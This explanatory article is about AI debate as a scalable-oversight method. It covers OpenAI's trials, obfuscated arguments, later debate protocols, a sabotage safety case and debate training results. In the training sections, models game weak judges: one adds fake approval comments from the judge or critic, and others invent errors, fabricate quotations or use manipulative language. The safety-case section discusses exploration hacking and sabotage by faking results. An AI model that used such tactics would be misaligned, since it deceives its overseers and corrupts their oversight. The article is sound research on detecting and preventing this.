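Both sides wrote at the same time, so neither gained by going first or last. Each side had to build a case as well as attack one, because the team knew from policy debate that attacking and defending may not be equally easy.

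The duty to concede or challenge was meant to prevent evasion. A debater could no longer answer an objection with another question, and one who challenged it had to be willing to lose the whole debate over it. The team also simplified the judge's job by telling judges to assume that exactly one debater was honest. A single exposed lie therefore decided the debate, and any claim both sides accepted counted as true.

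Who chose the objection for the next round mattered a great deal, because a dishonest debater with a free choice could return to the same pointless question until time ran out. Under a later rule, whoever chose lost a small part of their score. An honest debater who knew where the mistake was could accept this loss, because exposing the mistake would win back more than the deductions had taken. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument would lose points in every round and have no mistake to expose to recover them.

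Barnes and Christiano list two further fixes. One deals with claims that are true but misleading. They added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported when taken together, so the honest debater could dispute the overall impression without having to call any particular claim false.

The team's other repair was to score forecasts by how much probability they gave to what was true. This addressed a problem with exaggerated forecasts. Suppose an event is 98% likely, and the honest debater says so, but the dishonest one says 99.99%. The exaggerated forecast looks better each time the event happens, which is 98 times in 100. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what was true, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one when the event happens and loses about 5.3 when it doesn't. Over 100 such forecasts, the dishonest debater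 gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Focusing on one small point made it easier for debaters to shift the meaning of a short phrase, because the phrase was separated from the context that had explained it. A dishonest debater could argue that X is true and that X implies Y, using a weak sense of X to defend the first step and a strong sense to defend the second. The judge couldn't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters were also ambiguous when they had only 250 characters.

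Barnes considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but nobody could foresee all the questions an opponent might ask. A conversation with Chelsea Voss led to a better solution, which was to ask the opponent's question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

This is possible with an AI system because a computer can save a copy of it just after it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy a question of up to 200 characters. The opponent can also ask about ten identical copies the same question, without letting them communicate, and show the judge any of the answers. The copy has no information about which part of its argument the opponent is attacking, whereas a witness under cross-examination can often guess where the questions are leading.

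If the dishonest debater's copies all give X the same meaning, the debater is committed to it, and the honest debater attacks whichever step fails on that meaning. If the copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. A debater might instead refuse to answer clearly, but the opponent can quote the refusal if the debater relies on the claim later.

In theory, cross-examination extends what a debate can settle from the class of problems called PSPACE, which the original game covered, to a larger class called NEXP. NEXP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, even if the proof is exponentially long.

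The extra power shows in a debate about a computation of about a billion steps that uses more memory than the judge could ever read. The dishonest debater lies about the result. The honest debater wants to ask what the memory contained halfway through, challenge whichever half contains an error, and repeat. Without copies, the liar can describe the halfway point vaguely and change the details later. But the honest debater can ask copies from the start of the debate for any single bit of the memory at any step. If the answers are consistent, they amount to a complete record of the computation, and about 30 halvings lead to one false step. That step involves only a few bits, which the judge can check. If the answers are inconsistent, asking for the same bit several times reveals the inconsistency.

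Human debaters could only approximate cross-examination, because a person can't be copied. In one version, each debater had a teammate who read the debate up to the original statement and then answered the question in the debater's place. In another, both sides returned to the original statement after an unexpected answer and replayed the debate from there, which worked only if they co-operated. The trials therefore provide weaker evidence about cross-examination than about the other rules.

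Barnes and colleagues also worried the rule might make training unstable. The rule rewards a dishonest debater for being unpredictable to the opponent while agreeing with its own copies, and they thought the resulting game had no equilibrium. Some newer protocols leave out cross-examination, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists bringing it back as an open problem.

### The melting iceberg

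The puzzle about the air bubble shows how the rules fit together. In the book's version, an iceberg floats in a bath full to the brim, and the correct answer is that the water level doesn't change when the iceberg melts. As Physics Van's *Floating Ice* explains, a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so the melted ice exactly fills the space the ice had taken up below the surface. The bubble makes no visible difference because air weighs so little. People can find this hard to accept even after reading the solution. In the physics forum thread *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, neorich argued that the level should fall because the escaping air takes its weight with it.

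In OpenAI's debates, the dishonest side argued that the water would overflow. When the air escapes, the argument went, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. "Displacement" means the volume of water pushed aside, but "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the bubble together. Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and has a bubble of 100 cubic centimetres below the waterline:

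| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 800 cm³ | 900 cm³ |
| Air bubble | 100 cm³ | 0 cm³ |
| Total water pushed aside | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ |

The ice does push aside more water than before, but only because the bubble no longer pushes any. Under the final rules, the debate might go like this:

1. The dishonest debater claims that (a) the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, and (b) the water therefore spills over.
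2. The honest debater asks a copy saved at that moment whether "the iceberg" includes the air.
3. If the copy says that it means only the ice, the honest debater objects to (b), because the water spills over only if the total increases.
4. If the copy says that it includes the air, the honest debater objects to (a), because the total is the same before and after.
5. The dishonest debater must concede or challenge the objection. Conceding leaves them with no reason for the water to spill. If they challenge it, the next round is about that objection alone.

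By the end, the judge may only have to decide whether a bubble that has left the ice can still push water aside, which is much easier than the original puzzle.

### Arguments too large to check

By August 2020, the team thought that a practised honest debater should win under its rules. Barnes advertised for people with a talent for argument and deception to try to beat the team's trained honest debaters. Judges had five minutes to decide the final round. The team chose judges who correctly answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

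Barnes saw an early sign of the problem that defeated the rules while playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt farther from one of two pipes. Barnes was confident that, ignoring friction, it would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressure must be higher in one pipe and so water from that pipe would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, despite having written both arguments.

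This was an obfuscated argument, and the factoring example shows more clearly why the rules couldn't deal with one. A standard test can show that a number is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) without finding its factors. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that a certain 600-digit number is the product of two primes, but neither can find the primes. Alice claims that it has no factors. In an argument adapted from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, she divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into a thousand ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

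The smaller prime must lie in one of those ranges, so exactly one of the thousand claims is false. Bob has to choose a claim to challenge, and he can only guess. If he picks the right range, Alice divides it into another thousand. It would take about 100 rounds to reach a single number, and one wrong guess would leave Bob attacking a true claim for the rest of the debate. Cross-examination doesn't help him, because Alice's copies don't know where the factor is either and would answer every question consistently.

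Factoring is an unusual case, but Barnes and Christiano also found a general method for making obfuscated arguments. Suppose the bridge can't carry a 40-tonne lorry, but Alice wants to show that it can. Neither she nor Bob knows whether the bridge's deck weighs less than 200 tonnes. She claims that it does, and that a bridge with a deck that light can carry the lorry. One of these claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which without weighing the deck. Alice can then support each claim with two more in the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, exactly one claim is false however often she does this, so after ten rounds the error is in one of 1,024 claims.

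Barnes and Christiano could build arguments of this type for every physics question they had studied, and found no reliable way to tell them from honest ones. Honest arguments also contained dozens of claims. In one, the two debaters' probability estimates for any single claim differed by at most about 4 percentage points (nearly 100% versus 96%). To favour the honest side, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics.

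The evidence for how common the problem would be is weaker. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that dishonest debaters could win this way. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone with practice could produce them in general. Barnes thought a judge might notice something suspicious in an argument about mechanics, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looked like.

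One commenter suggested making both sides write out their whole argument in advance, so that Bob could search it for unsupported steps. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out, and debate was meant to settle questions whose full arguments are far longer. The team decided that no further change to its rules would solve the problem. Other researchers have since designed protocols to get around it, but in 2025 Buhl and colleagues still treated obfuscated arguments as the main way debate might fail to reach the answer that a full examination of the argument would give.

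## Protocols designed to defeat obfuscated arguments

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require him to point to Alice's error and he can't find it. After OpenAI's trials, researchers tried changing what he has to do. In doubly-efficient debate (2023), Alice must write out her whole argument so that Bob can check every step. In prover-estimator debate (2025), Bob only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. In a protocol from October 2026, he picks claims at random to check, and Alice loses if too few errors could overturn her conclusion.

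The theory behind all three treats human judgement as a black box. A debater or judge can ask it a short question and get a yes or no, but can't see how it reached the answer.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains doubly-efficient debate with a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find all the studies, discard any with clear flaws, and analyse the rest statistically. A person could judge whether any one study has a clear flaw, but checking every decision in the review would take far too long. The debate goes as follows:

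1. Alice carries out the plan and records every step. Where the plan calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. A person checks that step and nothing else. If it is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins.

Obfuscation fails here because every step is simple enough for a person, and therefore Bob, to judge. He can read the record from the beginning until he reaches the error. The same source compares this with the laws that Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, drafted for the state legislature. A few key phrases gave Moses enormous power, and the legislators who voted for them didn't realise how much. An opponent as expert as Moses could have pointed to those phrases, and the legislators would have needed to read only those.

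In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that the honest debater needs only slightly more computing time than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the record is. The result covers every problem whose answer people could check given enough time, including problems where Alice proposes her own plan and argues that it will work.

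Their main theorem allows for people who don't always give the same answer to the same question. In that case, Alice predicts the probability that a person would say "yes", and the two debaters combine random numbers to draw an answer that neither of them controls. If Bob challenges her prediction, the judge samples human answers to that one question and compares them with it. The number of samples is fixed, but the formula that Holland and colleagues reproduce puts it at about 20 million, even if errors in Alice's predictions affect the final answer no more than one for one. The theorem therefore describes how the required work grows, but it isn't a practical estimate of the total.

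The length of the record is a bigger problem. An AI may have learned to recognise a bad study almost instantly, but an explanation that a person could follow might be extremely long. If the review has 1,000 steps and each would take another 1,000 to explain, the full record has a million steps.

Alice could save work by writing only the first 1,000 steps, letting Bob pick one, and then explaining that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But Bob now has to choose before he sees any explanations, so Alice can again make an obfuscated argument by including one wrong step that neither of them can identify. One proposed repair would let Bob test Alice on related problems whose answers he had secretly planted, but it works for only some kinds of problem.

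### Estimating instead of finding the error

Prover-estimator debate keeps this shortcut but doesn't require Bob to find the error. In the earlier example of the 600-digit number, Alice falsely claims that none of her thousand ranges contains a factor.

Under OpenAI's rules, Bob could only guess which range to challenge. Under the new rules, he replies that Alice's main claim is almost certainly false and that each range has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the factor. Alice has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.001. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains almost nothing.

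The full protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has these moves:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
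4. The rules work out what these new estimates imply about the larger claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and he loses. If they differ in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice is honest and Bob dishonestly gives her true claim a probability of 10%. He may keep lying for several rounds, but the debate ends with a question that a person answers correctly, so the estimates must jump towards the truth at some point. Alice has said "too low" all along, so she receives a reward at the jump. Because the rewards grow each round, this gain is larger than all her earlier losses.

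Bob could avoid a visible jump by spreading his lie across many sub-claims. Suppose Alice's main claim is true only if 100 sub-claims are all true, and they are. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each sub-claim a 99% probability, which is only one percentage point from the truth, but if exactly one is false, her main claim must be false.

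The protocol therefore works only if Alice has a stable argument, in which small errors about the sub-claims can't cause a large error about the conclusion. If no sub-claim's probability is off by more than ε, the conclusion's probability must be off by at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ (100 in the example). The original version of the paper defined stability using the wrong probabilities, which made its main theorem incorrect. A July 2026 revision corrected it.

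An honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate of *d* rounds if she has a stable argument and can answer all its sub-claims. If she answers only a fraction of the questions correctly, Bob can hold her average reward close to that fraction of 1/ρ^(d+1), using computing power comparable to hers, so lying lowers her reward. If she has no stable argument, she loses on average even when she is right, so the protocol may fail to confirm a true answer, although it doesn't reward a false one.

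Requiring arguments to be stable rules out many good ones. A mathematical proof, for example, is unstable because one wrong step can ruin it. Beth Barnes, who had led OpenAI's trials, raised this problem in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She praised the technical work but did not think the protocol solved the original examples of obfuscation. The difficulty had always been telling long honest arguments from long flawed ones, and a judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting both. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem was.

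How much the restriction matters depends on how often people can find stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that one exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, since a majority vote among them can still be right if a few are wrong. The judge then needs to know whether the evidence is independent, because five engineers who copied their figures from the same survey would count as one source. For mathematical sub-claims, they suggest requiring a computer-checked proof and keeping the debate for less exact evidence.

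The protocol also assumes that Alice and Bob have similar abilities. A commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the two are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that it may be unrealistic to assume that the debaters are equally able or that one of them is truthful. They propose proofs by a single AI with no opponent. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also tries to avoid relying on a truthful AI, by using the overseer's control over how the model runs.

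### Checking at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of problems with a simpler game. Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so she must have misreported at least this share of all the papers:

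2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

Bob picks one of her supposed supporters at random. His chance of picking a misreported one is at least:

(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

He doesn't need any idea which papers are bad. A few random checks will probably expose Alice if she is lying.

Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 50 of them support the claim. A single error would overturn her majority, and checking one of the 50 at random would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Under the new protocol, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to error, and she loses.

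The measure of sensitivity, called fractional block sensitivity, comes from the theory of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. Its definition involves a hypothetical opponent who plants errors at random, always enough to overturn the conclusion, while keeping the highest chance of error in any sub-claim as low as possible. The fractional block sensitivity is 1 divided by that chance, so it is 4 if the opponent can get the chance no lower than 1 in 4. It equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable in the 2025 protocol.

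| Alice's argument about 99 papers | Fewest errors that overturn it | Chance that one random check finds an error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and 66 support the claim | 17 of the 66 | 26% | 3.9 |
| A majority is enough, and 50 support the claim | 1 of the 50 | 2% | 50 |
| All must support the claim, and all 99 do | 1 of the 99 | 1% | 99 |

In these examples, Bob should be equally likely to check any of the supporting papers. In other arguments, some sub-claims matter more, and he should check those more often. The calculation that measures sensitivity also gives him the right probabilities. The game then runs like this:

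1. Alice answers the question, breaks it into sub-claims and says which are true. The debaters have agreed beforehand how the answer depends on the sub-claims, for example by majority vote. If her sub-claims don't lead to her answer, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it exceeds an agreed limit, ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, he draws a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend what she said about it in the same way.
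4. After *d* rounds, a person judges whether Alice was right about the last sub-claim.

Bob can't gain by making a false objection about sensitivity, because anyone can repeat the calculation.

### The cost of catching a lie

If Alice's first answer is false, Bob's first draw lands on a false statement with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Alice now has to defend that statement, and his next draw has at least the same chance of landing on another false one. To catch her, he needs this to happen *d* times in a row, so his overall chance is at least:

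(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = 1/ρ^d

With a sensitivity limit of 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64. That sounds poor, but an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss exposes a false answer. The debaters can therefore play the game many times. The chance that a lying Alice survives *m* games is at most:

(1 − 1/ρ^d)^m

In the example, 293 games bring the chance of missing a lie below 1%. More generally, Li and colleagues show that making this chance very small requires a number of games proportional to ρ^d log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question.

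The alternative is to search the whole tree of sub-claims. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, three levels contain 980,199 sub-claims, of which 970,299 are on the bottom level.

| Method | Sub-claims Alice writes | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Search the whole tree | 980,199 | 970,299 |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 980,199 | 1 |
| Random checks, repeated 293 times | At most 87,021 | At most 293 |

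Doubly-efficient debate requires the least human effort, but Alice has to write out the whole tree and Bob has to read it. Random checking saves the AIs work but requires more human judgements, and the saving grows as debates get deeper. At six levels, the bottom of the tree has about 940 billion claims, while random checking takes about 19,000 games.

The protocol deals with obfuscated arguments mostly by rejecting them. Alice's argument about a thousand ranges has a sensitivity of 1,000, because a factor in any one range would defeat it. Bob objects and wins without finding the factor. He would also win against her 4,000-step load calculation for the bridge. But an honest engineer with a correct 4,000-step calculation would lose too, and would have to find more robust evidence, such as several independent load tests.

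### Honesty as a dominant strategy

In the 2026 protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best policy whatever the other side does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can follow the same plan against every Bob. Bob can use the same calculation and random draws against every Alice, including one whose tricks he has never seen.

The 2025 protocol guarantees less. For every strategy Alice might adopt, there is a strategy that lets Bob limit her reward, but he may need a different one for each. Suppose Bob has learned that Alice usually hides errors in her statistics, and he sets his estimates accordingly. If she starts hiding them in her choice of studies, he may have to learn new estimates. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply.

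The older guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Training would push Alice towards answering nearly all of them correctly, but the theorem doesn't rule out a few questions on which she can lie successfully. The newer guarantee applies to each question separately, which matters if the exceptions might be the questions on which lying would most benefit a dishonest system.

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that no protocol can do much better while it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least 4, the argument has three levels, and all the questions at the bottom are different. A checker who wants to be right 99% of the time then needs at least 63 answers from the black box, counting Bob's own predictions of what people would say. With fewer answers, the checker could miss every error in a well-spread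 set too often for 99% reliability, and a false argument looks exactly like a true one when all its errors are missed.

Any protocol that goes further will therefore need another source of information. The classical theorem that a single powerful prover can convince a weak checker about anything in PSPACE assumes that the checker can examine the program. People can't examine human judgement in that way, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt the method. They suggest that Bob might instead use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but they don't know how.

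### Training that went nowhere

All of these guarantees describe what good players could do, but training may not produce them. In the 2025 paper, the proof that a suitable Bob exists constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Nobody could carry out this procedure without already knowing those answers. The reward for honesty can also be small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/256, while the last round alone can add or subtract up to 1.

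In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained pairs of language models to play the prover-estimator game. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long, and stronger models stood in for the human judge. Both players started as copies of a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used versions with 3 billion and 8 billion. Guan and Hou updated Bob's model after every batch of debates and Alice's after every fifth batch, which fits the theorists' advice to let Bob adapt more often.

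Neither player learned much. In the main run, Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, Bob's estimates were close to 50% at every level, even though its prompt included the passage. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and training hardly changed its behaviour. Its sub-claims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, so a judge would learn almost nothing from such a debate.

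Guan and Hou conclude that models can't reliably learn the theory's incentives through ordinary training. They call the failures structural rather than a result of scale, but their evidence for this is thin. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and a model that barely changed during training may not have learned the game yet. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say their results don't refute the protocol.

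Bob's model did not improve in the experiment, which is still discouraging because its task was easier than the one in the theory. The model received labels showing which sub-claims counted as true, whereas in the theory Bob receives only the gains and losses from the game. Errors in those labels may be partly to blame. Guan and Hou propose making the labels reliable first, then training Bob alone, and only then letting the two models learn together.

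*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should make learning the main focus of this research. Showing that a judge could check an answer doesn't explain how to train a model to produce it. The 2026 protocol may be easier to train, since Bob's part is a calculation followed by a random draw, but Li and colleagues report no experiments.

### What a safety case would still need

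A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The agent works for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. The argument has four parts:

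1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays the game this well answers correctly almost every time.
3. Its error rate stays low after training, while people are using it.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause serious harm.

A protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments supports the second part but doesn't complete it. The theorems show that debate can approximate the result of exploring every possible argument and asking a person about each final claim, but that result must itself be correct. Random human mistakes should average out over training, but shared biases won't. The research questions must also have stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues had no evidence on whether they do.

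These protocols may also miss shifts in a word's meaning. If people judge only single claims at the end of the debate, they may never notice that Alice used "rating" in different senses in different sub-claims. Cross-examination could expose this, but neither prover-estimator debate nor the 2026 protocol includes it.

For the first part, the company would have to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reward. Bob might never use a strong counterargument because he doesn't want people to learn about it. One possible test is to stop training Alice, continue training Bob and see whether her reward falls. If it doesn't, the original training probably missed little. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get a reliable guarantee, and called this a major gap.

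The third part depends on continuing to run debates and retrain the agent for as long as it is in use, because a model might behave well in training and differently afterwards.

The fourth part relies partly on arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and gets at most 1% of them wrong. If effective sabotage would take 50 bad actions, the agent can't do enough damage with only 10 or so. This fails if the agent can continue its sabotage from one run to the next, so the company resets the data centre between runs. It also puts every finished paper through several debates and uses the paper only if it passes them all. However, Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a correct verdict doesn't control what else a debate's transcript conveys.

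The argument applies only where a few mistakes do limited harm. If one action could cause a disaster, a 1% error rate would be far too high, and retraining the agent afterwards would come too late.

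## Google DeepMind's debate training and the limit on critics

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported that debate training improved a capable language model's mathematics and largely kept its solutions from fooling the judge. In their game, Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker model judges whether her answer is right. This is much simpler than the prover-estimator debates in which Guan and Hou's small models learned little. The game worked only after the researchers limited how much Bob could write.

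### One model in two roles

A single model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice and Bob, under different instructions. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays fixed during training. The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. Working alone, the judge solves about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The larger model starts slightly below that level but soon passes it, so a weaker model ends up judging a stronger one.

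The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes for her, and Bob's is the remaining share, so if Alice gets six votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Alice and Bob can both reason privately before they write. The judge decides only whether Alice's final answer is correct, even if her reasoning is poor.

Alice always chooses her own answer, whereas the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) answered two-option reading questions and had to defend the wrong option half the time.

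The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. One leaves Bob out and rewards her based on the judge's verdict alone. The other replaces the judge with an answer key. Debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key, so in the main debate runs they used the true answers only to measure the results.

### Training with and without Bob

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked early and then fell as she learned to fool the judge. She did this mainly by adding comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%.

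In one problem, a boss gives a secretary nine numbered letters during the day, putting each on top of the pile, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished by lunchtime, and the task is to find how many orders are possible for the letters typed after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always came first after lunch, which gives 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, so the correct number is 704. Alice also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although this version had no Bob, and made up a judge's approval. The real judge accepted her answer. As training went on, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

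With Bob in the game, Alice stopped doing this, though she still took shortcuts. The best accuracy on the test problems was as follows:

| Alice's reward comes from | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain is only about two percentage points, and the data come from three runs without Bob, four with him and one with the true answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

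The judge's stable performance matters more, because the table compares the methods at their peaks and nobody can find the peak without knowing the true answers. A developer training a model to write research plans, for example, would see only the rising reward and would probably keep training long after the plans had started to get worse. Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, so stopping late did little harm.

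Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose three-quarters of Alice's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 70% of the time, but the coefficient is 0. The coefficient fell steadily without Bob but held up for much longer under debate.

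When the researchers matched each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, Alice seemed to improve for the first 40% of training and Bob for the first 25%. Two simpler remedies without Bob failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions made Alice learn faster how to fool it, and making her write in short numbered steps lowered her accuracy.

### Why Bob needed a word limit

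In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew longer, and because the judge was biased towards long critiques, Bob was soon winning almost every debate. Alice's accuracy collapsed. If she gets no votes whether her answer is right or wrong, her reward gives her no reason to prefer the right one.

Bob also sees the solution before he writes, so he can pick the criticism most likely to work against it, while Alice has to write something that will survive any criticism. In the main version of the game Alice never replies, so Bob doesn't need the long lists of arguments that school debaters use to run their opponents out of time.

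The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. The limit didn't apply to his private reasoning or to Alice's solution. Training went similarly under all three limits, and Alice reached similar peak performance.

A critic can expose a subtle mistake in a hundred words. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. She answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. Bob pointed out that her value depended on an equation having three real solutions when it had only one. The judge checked this and ruled against her. In another debate, Alice's solution was correct, but Bob invented an inconsistency in how she had treated zero. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected his objection.

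The limit kept the game balanced, but it didn't make Bob honest. In their post about the study, Kenton and colleagues describe him using bold type and capital letters, and insisting that the solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". He also quibbled about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers were meant to be real or complex. This sometimes won him a vote or two but rarely a majority. With a 150-word limit, he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

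The researchers concede that a short limit can also cut useful criticism. If Bob can't explain a subtle error in the space he has, the judge may miss it and reward a wrong answer. The rule that only the final answer counts makes this worse, because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer. If Bob found the wrong step in Alice's 4,000-step load calculation for the bridge, he would have about six sentences to explain the mistake and show that it changed the result. The researchers report no results for limits between 150 words and no limit, so a looser one might work as well.

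How well the limit works also depends on the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and kept its answers under 50 words. Bob then mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no reply, though she also used capitals and made accusations against Bob. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, letting her reply brought no benefit.

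### To confirm or to attack

The researchers gave Bob one of two instructions. The first calls him an "Honest Broker" whose main duty is to the truth. He must explain the one error that changes Alice's answer if she is wrong, or say that she is right if she is. The second tells him to give the strongest possible evidence against her solution. If he can't find an error, he must not suggest that the solution is correct and should instead tell the judge which part to check most carefully.

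By late in training, the two instructions produced the same behaviour. Bob often conceded at first but rarely did so later, even as an Honest Broker. We would expect this from his reward, since confirming a correct solution will probably earn him nothing, whereas a quibble that wins one vote in eight earns him 0.125. The comparison is small, however, because only one of the main runs used the second instruction.

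The same thing happened when the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Early in training she obeyed, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later she ignored it and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. But when they told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training, because the judge kept believing him and his reward therefore gave him no reason to stop.

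Kenton and colleagues are willing to let Bob lie, because only Alice's first answer is used after training. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The comparison is slightly off, since real lawyers are not allowed to lie to the court. Bob's lies still matter during training if they persuade the judge to reject correct solutions.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but when his reward depended on persuading the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for Bob to learn from it. Bob's bad critiques therefore don't prove that he can't recognise a good solution.

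A critic that is free to agree can still help a judge if it is not trained to win. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic decide whether to support the proposed answer. This improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, reducing the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in those three. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked what the critic said. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that such a critic would stop agreeing if training rewarded it only for defeating the answer.

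### Critics who rejected correct solutions

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar game, but its critics learned to exploit the judge. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge in the main comparison was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The proposed solutions improved in accuracy more than they did when the judge saw them without criticism, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

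The critics had learned to call every solution inadequate in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the game, they first agreed with the solution and then condemned it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

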